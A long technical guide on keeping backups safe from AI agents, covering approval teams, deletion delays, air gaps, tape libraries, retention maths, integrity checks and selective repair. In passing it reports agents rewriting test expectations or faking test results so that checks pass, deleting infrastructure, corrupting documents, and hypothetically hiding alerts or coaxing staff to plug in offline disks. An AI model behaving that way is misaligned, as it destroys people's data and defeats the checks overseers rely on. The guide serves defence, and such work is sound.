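AWS's *What is Multi-party approval?* lists four protected operations for backups: gaining or revoking access to a logically air-gapped vault for a restore, and adding or removing the vault's approval team. Deletion isn't among them, presumably because those vaults always have a compliance-mode lock.

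AWS warns that a company may lose access to its intact backups if an intruder gains root access to the backup account or the management account. To address this, AWS's *Multi-party approval for logically air-gapped vaults* recommends creating a second organisation for recovery, with its own sign-in system. In an emergency, staff use an account there to request access to the vault. Once an approval team agrees, staff can restore the data from a read-only view of the vault. An administrator of the original account can't remove the team without the team's approval.

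Someone who administered the sign-in system could reset an approver's password and vote in that person's name. To prevent this, AWS (2026) began emailing each approver a six-digit code in February, which they have ten minutes and three attempts to enter. In May, AWS (2026) announced the same check for votes on logically air-gapped vaults. Resetting a password is no longer enough to cast a vote, but an agent that can read two approvers' email could still get both codes. The company should therefore include the approvers' mailboxes, and whoever administers the mail system, in its search.

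### Delays and alerts

A deletion delay gives somebody time to cancel a deletion before the backups are destroyed. The NCSC says that a service using such a delay must raise an alert, and that the customer must be confident of receiving it even if an attacker controls the customer's own systems. It also says that customer accounts must not be able to empty the area where the service keeps deleted backups.

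The deletion delay should be longer than the longest period when nobody is checking alerts. If an agent schedules a deletion at 6 p.m. on the Thursday before a four-day holiday weekend and staff return at 9 a.m. on Tuesday, 111 hours will have passed. A 48-hour or 72-hour delay would run out before anybody read the alert. A week is safer and requires very little extra storage.

The NCSC wants alerts for mass deletion requests, backups that stop, and changes to retention, encryption or administrators' accounts. It also wants alerts for failed attempts, and these are especially useful with agents. If an agent tries to delete a locked export and the storage system blocks it, the export is still intact, and staff learn that the agent treats deletion as part of its task.

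The alert has to go somewhere the agent can't reach. If the agent manages the company's email, it could delete the alert or create a filter that hides it, perhaps while tidying up notifications. A text message sent from the backup account to two people's phones is harder to interfere with. A short daily message that everything is fine also helps, because staff can notice when it stops.

A delay can't help if the person who receives the alert approves the deletion. Alexey Grigorev appears to have written, in a reply in the comments on the DataTalks.Club account, that he saw the agent running "terraform destroy" and was "fine with it" because he didn't know the state file had changed. An alert should therefore name what will be deleted in words a tired person can understand, such as "all backups of the course database".

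### Where the separation usually leaks

The most common gap in this separation is probably a shared administrator directory, where one system manages the logins for both production and backups. An agent that handles IT support requests, including forgotten passwords, can then reset the backup administrator's password and register a new phone to receive the login codes. AWS warns that a single compromised credential can affect both backups and production when they share authentication, and its *REL09-BP02 Secure and encrypt backups* advises against using the same security domain for the two. The remedy is to administer backups through a few logins that exist only in the backup account.

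In the worked example, the deployment pipeline failed to keep the agent out because the agent had a token for the repository. Without that token, an agent might still propose a configuration change that a busy engineer approves. A commenter on Grigorev's post suggests giving the agent a read-only role for inspecting infrastructure and having a separate role, which a person must assume each time, for making changes. The commenter also recommends copying backups to a vault in another account, where Terraform's role can't delete them. With both measures, a bad approval could still destroy production but not those copies.

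When a company shares whole folders in a password manager, it can expose passwords the recipient doesn't need. For example, an agent needs one database password, and somebody gives it access to the "Infrastructure" folder, which also contains the backup account's root password. That root password should be in a different password manager or on paper.

An agent on the backup administrator's laptop can undo all of the cloud design, because it runs with the administrator's saved credentials and may be able to use a browser that is still logged in to the backup account. The Essential Eight requires privileged users to do privileged work in a separate environment, even at Maturity Level One. For a small backup account, a cheap laptop with nothing else on it is enough.

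Two-person approval can fail when approvers delegate it. An approver who gets 50 requests a week might ask an email assistant to handle the routine ones, and the assistant could then read the one-time code and vote. Two agents would have agreed to a deletion that the company believed two people had checked. OpenAI's account of one agent telling another to proceed with an unauthorised attack suggests that the second agent wouldn't necessarily object. A hardware key that somebody has to touch is better than an emailed code because software can't touch it.

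### Cost and slower restores

Most of the cost is storage, which comes to roughly $2,500 a month for the example company's weekly exports. AWS charges nothing extra for multi-party approval, but its usual charges for storage and transfers between regions still apply. The rest is staff time for managing a second set of logins, regularly searching permissions, and occasionally making repairs that can't be made with production credentials.

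The separation also slows a restore. Somebody has to find the spare laptop, get the approvals and copy 10 terabytes from another account before the database can start. Staff can still use the nightly snapshots to fix everyday mistakes. They need the separate copy only when the snapshots are gone or can't be trusted, and then having a copy matters much more than an extra hour or two.

An approval team can be slow or fail to answer. According to AWS, a team needs at least three approvers, and at least two of them have to approve. If each of three approvers has an 80% chance of answering within an hour at night, and their chances are independent, the probability of getting two answers is:

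(3 × 0.8² × 0.2) + 0.8³ = 0.896, or about 90%.

With five approvers, it rises to about 99%. A larger team also gives an attacker more people to deceive, so five is probably better than fifteen.

Approval teams also become less reliable as people leave or stop paying attention. AWS counts approvers as inactive if they have missed two or more sessions or their login no longer works. AWS's *Multi-party approval now supports approval team baselining* (2026) introduces test votes that reveal inactive approvers before an emergency. It is harder to remove the dependency on AWS's Northern Virginia region, the only one where AWS can store approval teams. A fault there could delay approvals for a vault in Europe.

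AWS says multi-party approval may be a poor fit when an operation can't wait or the risk doesn't justify the work. The example company could reasonably decide that a compliance-mode lock and a separate account are enough. Approval is more valuable where the company can't lock its backups and somebody must be able to delete them early.

### A version for two people

A company with two founders can't fill AWS's minimum team by itself, and it doesn't need a second organisation. Suppose its database is 20 gigabytes and both founders use coding agents every day. They could set up the following in an afternoon:

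- One founder opens an account with a different provider, using a new email address, a separate payment card and a hardware key. Neither founder saves its password on a computer that runs an agent.
- A nightly job uploads an export with a credential that can only add files. The storage keeps old versions and locks each one for 30 days in compliance mode.
- The new account texts both founders if an export is missing, much smaller than usual, or the target of an attempted deletion.
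- The other founder keeps the account's recovery codes, the spare hardware key and a printed copy of any encryption key in a sealed envelope away from the office.

Thirty exports of 20 gigabytes come to 600 gigabytes, or $30 a month at five cents per gigabyte. The founders can do the permission search on one sheet of paper, starting with everything saved on their laptops.

This version depends more on the lock than the larger one does, because either founder could be tricked into opening the account. It also relies on the founders not to take shortcuts. It is most likely to fail if an export breaks, a founder asks an agent to fix it, and the agent asks for the backup account's password. The founder should instead sign in on a clean device and inspect the account personally, or give the agent a copy of the error message.

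## Offline copies and air gaps

The two founders' second account is still on the internet, so it is safe only while its lock holds or its password stays away from their agents. A disk in a drawer doesn't depend on either condition because it is protected by an air gap, which means that no network path leads to the copy and no request can reach it. A permission leaves the path in place and relies on a computer to refuse the request, so a wrong setting, a stolen login or a software bug can let the request through.

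A glossary from the US agency CISA (2020) defines an air gap as a separation between two systems that have no physical connection, where any data that moves between them is moved by hand, under human control. The requirement for manual transfer rules out robots and timers that make the connection automatically, because software can operate them.

Google relied on an air gap in February 2011, when a bug in its own storage update emptied the accounts of 0.02% of Gmail users. Google kept copies of each mailbox in multiple data centres, but the bug deleted several of them (Treynor, 2011, *Gmail back soon for everyone*). It could not delete the backup tapes because they were offline. Google had chosen to run the faulty program on its own storage, much as a company chooses to run an agent.

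### What can still reach each kind of copy

| Copy | Who or what can reach it |
|---|---|
| Ejected tape or unplugged disk on a shelf | Anyone who can enter the room |
| Disk that staff rotate with another | Any program with write access to it, while it is plugged in |
| Tape in a robotic library | The backup software, and anyone who can give it commands |
| Vault with a scheduled link | Copying traffic while the link is open, and the vault's administrators at any time |
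| Vault behind a one-way link | Whatever production sends, but nobody in production can log in |
| "Logically air-gapped" cloud vault | Anyone with the right permissions, within limits the provider enforces, and the provider itself |

A tape library is a cabinet in which a robot moves cartridges between storage slots and drives. Tape companies disagree about whether a cartridge in a slot is offline. Horison's *Tape Air Gap Anchors Security Ecosystem* (2022), which the tape maker Fujifilm publishes, counts such a cartridge as air-gapped because no system can read or write it there. Quantum's *Rollerblades Grocery Carts and Ransomware* (2020) says tapes left in a library are not offline.

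Quantum is right for this purpose, because software can make the robot load the tape. Veeam's *Erase-VBRTapeMedium* documents a command that erases a list of tapes at once, with an optional confirmation prompt. By default, it clears only each tape's header, which is quick, and moves the tape to a pool of free media for later jobs to overwrite. The command does not erase offline or protected tapes. But Veeam's *Erasing Tapes* instructs users to switch off a tape's protection before erasing it, and an agent could do the same if the protection is a software setting.

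An agent that handles tapes doesn't need permission to erase them. In a forum thread, Veeam product manager Dmitry Popov lists the permissions of a "tape operator" role, which include ejecting and cataloguing tapes but not erasing them (Popov, in *tape erase for new tape*).

Tape libraries also offer partial isolation. An operator can pull a magazine of tapes partly out by hand, and Horison says the robot then can't pick those tapes until somebody pushes the magazine back in. IBM's *Safeguarded Tape* describes a section of the library that has no drives and is invisible to backup programs. Only administrators with two-factor login can retrieve tapes from it. This section would stop an agent that controls the backup software, but not one that can use an administrator's open session on the library. IBM calls a tape on a shelf the best protection.

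A one-way link, or data diode, is usually an optical fibre with a transmitter at one end and only a receiver at the other. If it points towards the vault, an agent in production can't log in to the vault or explore it, because no reply comes back. But the link can carry deletion commands as well as backups, so the receiving program must accept only new files. Production also can't confirm that a backup arrived, so somebody has to check inside the vault.

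### How often a scheduled link is open

Several vendors sell vaults that connect to production only while copying. In Dell's *Logical air gap*, the vault's firewall opens one port for incoming data and closes it when the copy finishes. Suppose such a vault is connected for 2 hours in every 24. The chance that a single command at a random moment finds it connected is:

2 ÷ 24 = 0.083, or 8.3%.

An action that lasts hours is more likely to overlap with the connection. A six-hour action that starts at a random time overlaps if it begins during the two-hour connection or in the six hours before it, so the chance is 8 ÷ 24, or 33%.

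| Connection | One command at a random moment | Six-hour action starting at a random moment |
|---|---|---|
| 10 hours a day | 42% | 67% |
| 2 hours a day | 8.3% | 33% |
| 30 minutes a day | 2.1% | 27% |
| 2 hours a week | 1.2% | 4.8% |
| 1 hour a month | 0.14% | 1% |

The first row describes a plausible case. A Dell demonstration sets a replication window of 10 hours, although the link closes earlier if the copy finishes. The faulty deletions at Kyoto University ran for 43 hours, so they would have overlapped with any daily connection.

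These percentages apply only if the timing is random. Companies tend to schedule both backups and maintenance for the quietest part of the night. If the example company's vault opens at 2 a.m. and its agent starts cleaning up at the same time, the vault is reachable every time the agent runs. An agent that waits for the link or runs the copy itself can also reach the vault every time.

Oracle's *Introducing ZDLRA Virtual Air Gap* recommends opening the link at random times set by the vault. This protects against a clash between two schedules, but not against an agent that watches for the opening. Oracle's production-side software regularly checks whether the vault is reachable and resumes copying when it is, so an agent that controls the machine running this software could also detect when the link opens.

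An agent that reaches the vault can't necessarily destroy what is in it. If it can use only the copying port, it might send bad data or break the copy, but it could delete older backups only if the copying process passes deletions on and the vault has no retention lock. Dell's demonstration selects "None" as the lock type, which is a poor choice for a company worried about deletion. A plugged-in USB disk usually has no comparable protection, and a program with write access can wipe it in seconds.

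The vault may also be reachable through its management network. Dell's *Data Domain* explains that the vault's management interface stays enabled while the copying interface is off, and Oracle's design also keeps its management network open. That network must have no route from production, or an agent there could still reach the vault while the scheduled link is closed.

### The NCSC's offline rule

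The NCSC began to stress offline backups after seeing victims who had backed up their data properly but kept every backup online, where ransomware encrypted the backups too. In *Offline backups in an online world* (August 2019), NCSC researcher James L asks readers whether at least one of their backups is offline at any given time. A company should connect a backup only when necessary and never connect all of them at once. It needs at least two disks, because a single disk is online whenever data is being copied to it. He also points out that the 3-2-1 rule doesn't require any copy to be offline.

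Nobody can unplug cloud storage, so James L suggests three ways to make it "cold". The machines that send backups should have no valid credentials while the storage is idle. Even during a copy, they should only be able to add data. The storage should also refuse all connections when no copy is running. He says this last measure gives the same confidence as unplugging a drive.

Treating cold cloud storage as offline because it refuses connections is reasonable for ransomware on an office computer, but it overstates the protection against an agent with an administrator role. The refusal is a setting on the control plane, and an agent that can change the setting can reconnect the storage. Cold cloud storage therefore still needs a separate account, unlike an unplugged drive, which has no such setting.

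### What a logical air gap separates

Dell defines a logical air gap as a physical connection with logical isolation, meaning that software keeps the two sides apart. The UK Department for Education's guide for schools, *Implementing the 3-2-1 backup strategy*, uses the term just as loosely, listing both write-once cloud storage and an unplugged external drive as "air-gapped". An agent with the right permission can send requests to the cloud storage but not to the unplugged drive.

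AWS's *Logically air-gapped vault* sets out in some detail what the cloud version separates.

| Aspect | What is separate | What is shared |
|---|---|---|
| Storage | An account owned by the AWS Backup service holds the backups | The provider is the same |
| Encryption key | AWS owns the key by default | A customer who supplies a key can still lose it |
| Deletion | A compliance-mode lock is always on, with retention of at least seven days | The customer uses the same control plane as for other backups |
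| Ownership and billing | Other accounts can restore from a shared vault | One customer account owns the vault, and its backups depend on that account staying open |

This would protect the example company from its agent very well. AWS's sample vault has the same lock date and creation date, so it apparently has no grace period. But the separation consists of rules that AWS enforces. If somebody closes the account that owns the vault, an approval team can still restore the backups during the 90-day suspension, but not afterwards. A disk in the office safe would survive the account's closure, a dispute with AWS, or a serious fault at AWS.

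An agent can also stop new copies from reaching such a vault without touching the vault itself. To copy a server image, AWS briefly shares it with an account outside the customer's organisation. AWS warns that the copy will fail if automated security tools revoke outside sharing. An agent told to "remove any external access" could easily cause the same failure.

### What disconnection costs

Offline copies rely on people, who are unreliable. Quantum says that people lose, misfile and drop tapes, and that paying them to move boxes is a waste. Quantum has a commercial interest in saying so, because it sells an in-library vault as the alternative, but anyone who has relied on a colleague to swap a disk every week will recognise the problem. A missed swap rarely has immediate consequences, so one can easily turn into three months of missed swaps.

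Offline restore points are also older. If the example company makes an offline copy on the first of each month and loses everything else on the 30th, it loses 29 days of orders. Copying more often reduces the loss, but it takes more work and the disks are connected more often.

Restores are also slower. Someone must first fetch the disk, and reading 10 terabytes from it at 150 megabytes per second takes about 18.5 hours, compared with five and a half at the speed assumed for the nightly snapshots. Newman (2021), in *Tape Won't Work for Ransomware Protection*, argues that tape vendors' claims lack engineering rigour, partly because recovering terabytes from a tape drive is so slow. Gmail's recovery supports his point about speed. Treynor had to explain why users were waiting hours instead of milliseconds, and most of the affected accounts did not return to normal until 2 March, three days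 after the fault. *Data Integrity*, a chapter in Google's book on running reliable services, later used the incident to show that four days is a long time for data to be unavailable. But the users did get their mail back, so slow recovery is a better reason to add faster copies than to give up tape.

A running server can report a bad disk, but disconnected media can fail without anyone noticing until they are next plugged in. Google automated much of the work of detecting such failures, and slides from a talk at QCon New York list restore testing, integrity checks and the handling of broken tapes. Each time it swaps disks, a small company can test the one it plugs in by restoring some files before overwriting anything. A second disk helps most if it is a different model and is transported separately.

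### Automation that closes the gap

A company should automate the tests and reminders for its offline backups but leave connecting them to a person or to a system that production can't control. The work is tedious, so somebody will eventually want to automate all of it, and an agent will seem ideal for the job.

Software controls the network link to a scheduled vault. Dell's *Configure Cyber Recovery policies* requires a dedicated administrator account on the vault's storage system so that Dell's software can open and close the link. An agent that gets that login can do far more than open the link. On Oracle's appliance, one command sets the link to open, closed, or open for a set number of minutes. A company can require several people to approve the open and closed settings. Oracle doesn't mention approval for the timed setting, so a buyer should test whether one person, or one agent, can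 use it to open the link for a very long time. The link also starts open after set-up, so somebody has to remember to close it.

Tape libraries have the same weakness. If staff eject tapes into the library's door but leave them there, software may be able to pull them back in. The tapes are offline only once somebody has removed them.

Many companies pay a firm to collect their tapes and store them in an off-site warehouse. These firms often take orders online or by email, sometimes including orders to destroy old media. An agent that handles suppliers could order the destruction of 200 tapes to save on storage fees, and the firm would carry it out. The company should tell the firm in writing to phone a named person before it destroys anything or returns more than one set of tapes.

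An agent can get an offline disk reconnected by asking an employee. If it reports that a job failed and asks for the backup disks, a helpful employee may plug in both. The NCSC's rule of never connecting every backup at once limits the damage, provided the employee knows that the rule also applies to requests from the agent.

### When an unplugged disk is better than a cloud vault

Suppose a charity has five staff and 300 gigabytes of data. Its manager runs an agent on a laptop that is logged in to everything the charity uses, including its email and cloud storage. A cloud vault would protect the charity only if somebody set the lock correctly, kept the vault's password off that laptop and read the alerts. The charity has no IT staff, so the manager would have to do this, and would probably save the password in the laptop's browser.

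Two external disks need much less skill. Once a month, the manager or a colleague would:

1. Stop every agent, or preferably use a computer that has never run one.
2. Plug in the disk with the older copy, and check that a few files on it open.
3. Copy the data, including exports from online services, since much of a small organisation's work is in email and shared documents.
4. Open some of the new files, unplug the disk and take it to another building.

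At 100 megabytes per second, the copy takes about 50 minutes, so the disk is connected for roughly an hour a month. If something wipes the disk during that hour, the charity still has last month's copy on the other disk. The Department for Education suggests the same monthly schedule for schools and says the drive should be encrypted. The charity should keep the encryption password on paper, away from the disk.

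The disk is a better choice than the vault if the data fits on it, the organisation could rebuild a month of changes from bank statements and sent emails, and nobody has the time or knowledge to run a second cloud account properly. An online shop with hundreds of orders a day could not rebuild a month of changes, so it needs a locked cloud copy every night and should treat the disk as an extra. The vault is also better if all the staff work from home or would forget the disk within a few months.

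## Silent corruption that outlasts the retention window

A backup preserves any errors in the data copied to it, whether it is a disk in a drawer or an export in a locked bucket or separate account. If an agent writes wrong values to the example company's live database and nobody notices until the backups made before the error have expired, the company will have intact backups but no correct copy of its data.

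Plausible errors are the most likely to go unnoticed. *MATRA* (2026), which models risks from AI agents, describes a hypothetical agent that misunderstands a booking system's database and cancels every booking older than 90 days, including paid and confirmed ones. The database accepts the command because "cancelled" is an ordinary booking status. The company may learn of the mistake only when a customer turns up for a trip they booked four months ago.

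### When a clean copy survives

Suppose an agent makes such an error at noon on day 0. The last clean snapshot dates from 2 a.m. that morning, and with 30-day retention the provider deletes it at 2 a.m. on day 30. Somebody has to notice the error and save that snapshot before then. The condition is:

detection delay + response time < retention window − age of the newest clean copy when the error occurred

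As a rule of thumb, a clean copy survives only if the detection delay, the time between the error and its discovery, is shorter than the retention window. The rule leaves out the age of the newest clean copy when the error occurs, which is at most a day with nightly backups. It also leaves out the response time, which can be short because staff only have to extend the copy's retention or duplicate it.

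Nobody knows the delay in advance, but a company can estimate how often its window will be too short. The simplest assumption is that an undiscovered error has the same chance of coming to light every day. Delays then follow an exponential distribution, and the chance that an error outlasts the window is:

P = e^(−window ÷ mean delay)

If errors take 20 days to find on average, a 30-day window fails with probability e^(−1.5), or 22%. A 90-day window fails with probability e^(−4.5), or 1.1%.

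| Retention window | Mean delay of 10 days | Mean delay of 20 days | Mean delay of 40 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 days | 50% | 70% | 84% |
| 30 days | 5% | 22% | 47% |
| 90 days | 0.01% | 1.1% | 11% |
| 180 days | Under 0.01% | 0.01% | 1.1% |

Only the ratio of the retention window to the time it takes to find an error matters, so tripling the window helps as much as finding errors three times faster. Finding errors faster also means that less good work accumulates on top of them.

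The formula probably underestimates how often long retention windows fail. Suppose customers spot 80% of errors after five days on average, but the other 20% take 80 days on average because they affect records that people rarely open. The mean is still 20 days. A 30-day window now fails 14% of the time, less often than the formula predicts, but a 90-day window fails 6.5% of the time, about six times as often as predicted.

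### How long intruders go unnoticed

There seem to be no good figures for how long agents' silent errors go unnoticed. The nearest equivalent is dwell time, the time an intruder spends in a network before being found. Sophos' *Nowhere, man* (2026) reports a median of three days over 661 cases, most of them at organisations with fewer than 1,000 employees. The median was two days for customers whose systems Sophos already monitored and five days for those that called in its incident-response team. Ransomware intruders probably had shorter dwell times than average, because the longest median, six days, came from incident-response cases without ransomware.

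Mandiant's investigations found longer delays. Kutscher gives a median of 14 days in 2025, up from 11 the year before, and a median of 122 days both for espionage cases and for cases involving North Korean IT workers who had obtained jobs under false identities. According to Help Net Security, victims that found the intrusion themselves took about nine days, and those told by outsiders took a median of 25.

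The table shows how often a retention window would be too short if silent errors had the same medians and followed an exponential distribution. The 20-day mean used earlier corresponds to a median of about 14 days.

| Median delay | 30-day window too short | 90-day window too short |
|---|---|---|
| 3 days | 0.1% | Under 0.001% |
| 9 days | 10% | 0.1% |
| 14 days | 23% | 1.2% |
| 25 days | 44% | 8% |
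| 122 days | 84% | 60% |

A company can't adopt the ransomware figure for agents, because ransomware gangs often announce themselves and agents don't. In Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026), the attackers told the victim about the intrusion in 44% of ransomware cases. People may still notice an agent's errors quickly, because the agent usually isn't hiding them and the data is used every day. Customers may complain about a wrong price on a popular product within the hour, but a wrong birth date in a pension record could last for decades. In the reports collected by Zhong and colleagues, most users noticed harm at once, but 10% noticed it only later.

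### Thirty copies spread over eight months

A longer window is cheap for the example company's incremental snapshots. Ninety nights of changes take about 9 terabytes on top of the 10-terabyte base, so storage would cost about $950 a month instead of $650. Ninety full exports would cost $45,000 a month at the same price per terabyte.

A tiered schedule reaches further back without adding copies. The company could keep daily copies for 14 days, weekly copies for eight weeks and monthly copies for eight months, 30 in all. Suppose the agent damages the data at noon on day 0, somebody notices on day 45, and the last weekly copy before the damage dates from day −3.

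| Schedule | Copies left on day 45 | Newest clean copy | Work that a full rollback discards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 daily copies | Days 16 to 45 | None | Rollback is impossible |
| 90 daily copies | Days −44 to 45 | Day 0, at 2 a.m. | About 45 days |
| 14 daily, 8 weekly and 8 monthly copies | Daily from day 32, weekly from day −10, monthly for eight months | Day −3 | About 48 days |

Both schedules keep the same number of copies, but only the tiered one still has a clean copy. Its restore points are further apart, however. The weekly copy from day −3 expires on day 53, leaving a monthly copy as the newest clean one, and that copy may predate the error by a month. A full rollback on day 60 could therefore discard about 90 days of work.

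Each tier also needs a retention lock that lasts as long as its copies are meant to be kept. If the company locks every export for 30 days by default, an agent with permission to delete files could remove a monthly copy on day 31, long before its planned expiry. The company should set the longer lock when it creates the copy. Long locks also keep personal data in backups for longer after it has been erased from live systems, so it makes sense to limit the monthly tier to the data that would be hardest to rebuild.

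### What the errors look like in experiments

In public reports of agents damaging files, Zhong and colleagues found that more of the harmful operations were writes (44%) than deletions (39%). Some agents had replaced real content with data they had generated.

*LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026) describes the most detailed experiment on this. The researchers assembled 310 work environments from 52 fields, such as accounting, crystallography and music notation. Each environment was built around real documents and had five to ten editing tasks, all of them reversible. For example, a model splits a non-profit's accounting ledger into separate files by expense type, then merges them back into one file in date order. A model that made no mistakes would reproduce the original ledger, so the researchers could score the result without preparing a correct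 answer. They ran ten of these round trips in a row, with a fresh session for each of the 20 edits, and compared the content of the result with the original using a program written for each field.

By the end, the 19 models had lost or corrupted half of the content on average. The three best, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, lost 19%, 27% and 28.5%. When the researchers extended the test to 100 edits, less than 60% of the original content survived GPT-5.4's edits, and the losses showed no sign of levelling off.

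For backups, the way the damage built up matters more than the averages. Models often completed several round trips almost perfectly and then lost 10 to 30 points or more in one. These large failures accounted for about 80% of the damage, and 38% of the runs with Gemini 3.1 Pro contained at least one such failure. Laban and colleagues also found that weaker models mostly deleted content, whereas the strongest ones mostly altered it incorrectly. A ledger with some wrong amounts is much harder to recognise as damaged than one with a page missing.

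An early spot check was a poor guide to the final score. GPT-5 and Kimi K2.5 both scored about 91% after two edits, but GPT-5 ended at 48% and Kimi at 64%.

These percentages are not estimates for a production database. In the main test, models had to write out whole documents again, while an agent using SQL changes only the records its command selects. In a follow-up test, four GPT models did 6 points worse on average with tools, but the researchers had built only a basic agent. On Python code, 17 of the 19 models finished without meaningful losses. Microsoft's *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability*, from the same team, calls the benchmark a stress test and points out that production systems can add verification steps. Microsoft sells such systems, but this is a fair point. Newer models may also do better, since the GPT family's score rose from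 14.7% to 71.5% in 16 months.

Agents make similar mistakes with individual records. *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (2026) describes a retail test with two customers who matched the same search. When the lookup returned the wrong customer first, agents changed that customer's account. They did so less often when the lookup showed every match.

In *When the Application Layer Is Disposable* (2026), models wrote database commands that were meant to follow six business rules. Every response would have broken the relevant rule without causing an error. The paper recommends enforcing such rules as constraints in the database itself, where they apply to every write. For example, a constraint could reject any write that marks a paid booking as cancelled unless the record includes a refund. A constraint only helps if the agent can't remove it, and it can't catch a wrong value that obeys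 all the rules.

Software tests can also miss this kind of damage. *When Models Edit Too Much* (2026) examined 530 code repairs by five frontier models that passed their tests but changed far more than necessary. Of these, 34.7% had altered the program's outputs, its side effects or the data it modified. If such a program writes to a database, the damage starts with the next release and looks like normal operation.

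### Checks that find wrong data

A company can shorten the detection delay by checking its data instead of waiting for complaints. The first kind of check uses checksums, which are short codes calculated from a record's contents. If even one digit of the record changes, so does its checksum. The company can calculate a checksum for every record that should never change again, such as a paid invoice, and recalculate it each night. Kaya and colleagues identified their protected records by a checksum of the original fields only, so that adding a new field didn't count as damage.

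Checksums don't detect errors in records that people still edit, or errors that predate the first checksum. The company also has to keep a list of the records, or it won't notice when one disappears. Many backup programs calculate their own checksums, but these only confirm that the backup matches the data the program read, even if that data was already wrong.

Marker rows are records whose correct values the company knows in advance, such as the orders of an invented customer. Kaya and colleagues marked every fiftieth record. If an agent damages n records at random, the chance that it misses all the markers is:

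0.98^n

Damage to 10 records would hit a marker only 18% of the time, but damage to 100 would hit one 87% of the time, and damage to 200 would hit one 98% of the time. Markers can also reveal a change with the wrong scope. In one of the experiment's tasks, the agent had to raise order totals by 10% for customers in Turkey. After that change, a marker order from Germany should stay the same, and one from Turkey should rise by exactly 10%. Markers are poor at catching an error in a single customer's record, and an agent asked to remove test data may delete the markers.

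Row counts and totals are easy to collect, but they can miss extensive damage. Suppose the faulty script described earlier rounds a million account balances, averaging $5,000, to the nearest thousand. The number of rows doesn't change, and the upward and downward errors mostly cancel out. The total would typically move by about $300,000 out of $5 billion, or 0.006%, which ordinary daily transactions could easily hide. Counting how many balances end in three zeros would expose the error at once, but somebody has to think of that check beforehand. Totals are better at catching missing data and values that are all wrong in the same direction.

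Comparing successive backups requires less foresight. A program lists every record that differs between last night's backup and the one before, and staff look for anything unusual, such as thousands of changed birth dates. They can also check the size of each incremental snapshot. The example company's snapshots usually add about 100 gigabytes, so one that adds 2 terabytes suggests that something has rewritten a fifth of the database. This method works well for the sudden, large failures that Laban and colleagues observed, but it misses a small error among the day's legitimate changes and damage that an agent spreads thinly over several weeks.

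Reconciliation compares the database with independent records, such as bank statements, suppliers' invoices or a count of warehouse stock. It can find errors that look normal in every other respect. If an agent credits a payment to the wrong customer, the total is still correct, but that customer's account no longer matches the payment processor's records. *Schemas That Hold* (2026) tested reconciliation in a system where agents proposed how to load scientific tables into a database and ordinary code checked the result. The system reconciled 45.1 million values and quarantined or recorded all nine planted errors. Nine errors is a small sample, however, and the system had the original files to compare with. Much of a company's data, such as notes on why a customer received a discount, has no independent record to check it against.

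A scheduled check also limits how long the errors it can catch go unnoticed. If the company reconciles its accounts once a month and needs five days to do it, an error might go unnoticed for 36 days. A 30-day retention window is then too short, but 45 days would be enough. Data that only the annual audit examines needs a clean copy from more than a year ago, and the eight-month schedule doesn't keep copies that long. The company can either keep one copy a year for longer or check that data more often.

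### Keeping the checks away from the agent

An agent that can edit a check may make it pass without fixing the data. In several reports collected by Zhong and colleagues, agents changed what a software test expected instead of repairing the faulty program, and one agent generated fake test results. If the example company asked an agent to fix a failing nightly check, the agent could similarly recalculate the stored checksums from the damaged records. Every later check would then pass, and the correct checksums would be gone.

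The checks should therefore run in the backup account. A program there restores the newest backup to a temporary machine, runs the checks and sends the results to two people. The reference checksums are kept in locked storage, and the program's code is kept outside the repository that the agent can change. Restoring all 10 terabytes takes hours, so the company might run the full check weekly and check only its most important tables every night. The full check also tests whether the backup can be restored.

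Keeping the agent from changing the checks makes legitimate changes a little slower. When the company adds a product line or changes how it stores prices, the checks need updating. The agent can write the new version, but someone who understands the data should read and install it. The agent's report of its work can't replace these checks, because it may omit the damage.

### Repairing only the damaged fields

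A full rollback on day 45 would restore the correct values but lose 48 days of orders. It's usually better to keep the live database and repair only what the agent damaged.

Staff should first extend the retention of the oldest copies, because the clean one may be about to expire. They should then restore a copy from before the damage and one from soon after it, each on its own machine. Neither machine should be able to reach production, send email or take payments. Mandiant recommends this kind of isolated environment for cleaning and validating data after ransomware attacks.

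Suppose the agent rounded customers' credit limits to the nearest thousand on day 0. The tiered schedule has weekly copies from day −3 and day 4. A program can compare both with the live database, field by field:

| Customer | Day −3 | Day 4 | Live on day 45 | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $12,480 | $12,000 | $12,000 | Put back $12,480 |
| B | $7,310 | $7,000 | $9,500 | Ask staff, because somebody has changed the limit since |
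| C | $5,000 | $5,000 | $6,000 | Leave it, because rounding made no difference |
| D | No record | No record | $8,250 | Leave it, because the customer joined later |

Programmers call this a three-way merge. If the agent changed 40,000 limits and staff have since edited 3% of them, the program can repair 38,800 automatically and leave 1,200 for people to review. Customer B's new limit may be correct, or an employee may have calculated it from the wrong one.

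The comparison doesn't show who made a change. An employee might have deliberately lowered customer A's limit to $12,000 on day 2. To rule this out, the company needs a log that shows which identity made each change, and the agent needs its own identity. The company also has to keep the log as long as the backups. Mandiant warns that the usual 90-day log retention is too short for investigating some intrusions, including a group of cases that averaged 393 days. A company that keeps monthly backups for eight months but logs for only 90 days would have the old values but no reliable way to tell which ones to restore.

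Some fields have to be recalculated rather than copied from the backup. An account balance changes with every payment, so restoring the balance from day −3 would erase every payment since. If the database still has the individual payments, the program can recalculate the balance from them. The repair must also cover anything that other programs calculated from the wrong values, such as interest charges or invoices. If an invoice has already gone out, the company will have to correct it with the customer.

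Before changing the damaged production database, staff should back it up, because it holds the only copy of the last 45 days' good work. They can then try the merge on a restored copy, run the checks again and have somebody inspect a sample of the repaired records. The production merge should run as a single transaction, so that the database either completes all the changes or cancels them all.

Selective repair gets harder as the damage spreads. It works well for one field that one script changed on one day. If an agent has rewritten thousands of documents over several months, there may be no single clean date to restore from, and employees may have built their own edits on the agent's mistakes. Somebody then has to compare versions and decide what each document should contain. If the last clean copy has expired, the company has to look for the old values elsewhere. For the rounded credit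 limits, it might have to work from the letters in which it first told customers their limits.

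## Restoring after an agent has damaged production

Repairing individual fields works when most of the live database is still good. If an agent deletes the whole database, the company has to rebuild it from a backup. Suppose the example company's agent deletes the database and all 30 nightly snapshots at 5 p.m. on a Thursday, and only the locked weekly exports in the separate backup account survive. Staff should do four other jobs before they copy the newest export back into production.

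| Step | Why it comes at this point | What can go wrong if it comes later |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Stop the agent and its scheduled jobs | The damage may still be spreading | The agent changes more data while staff investigate |
| 2. Revoke every credential it could have used | Another session can carry on with the same token | The agent deletes the restored database |
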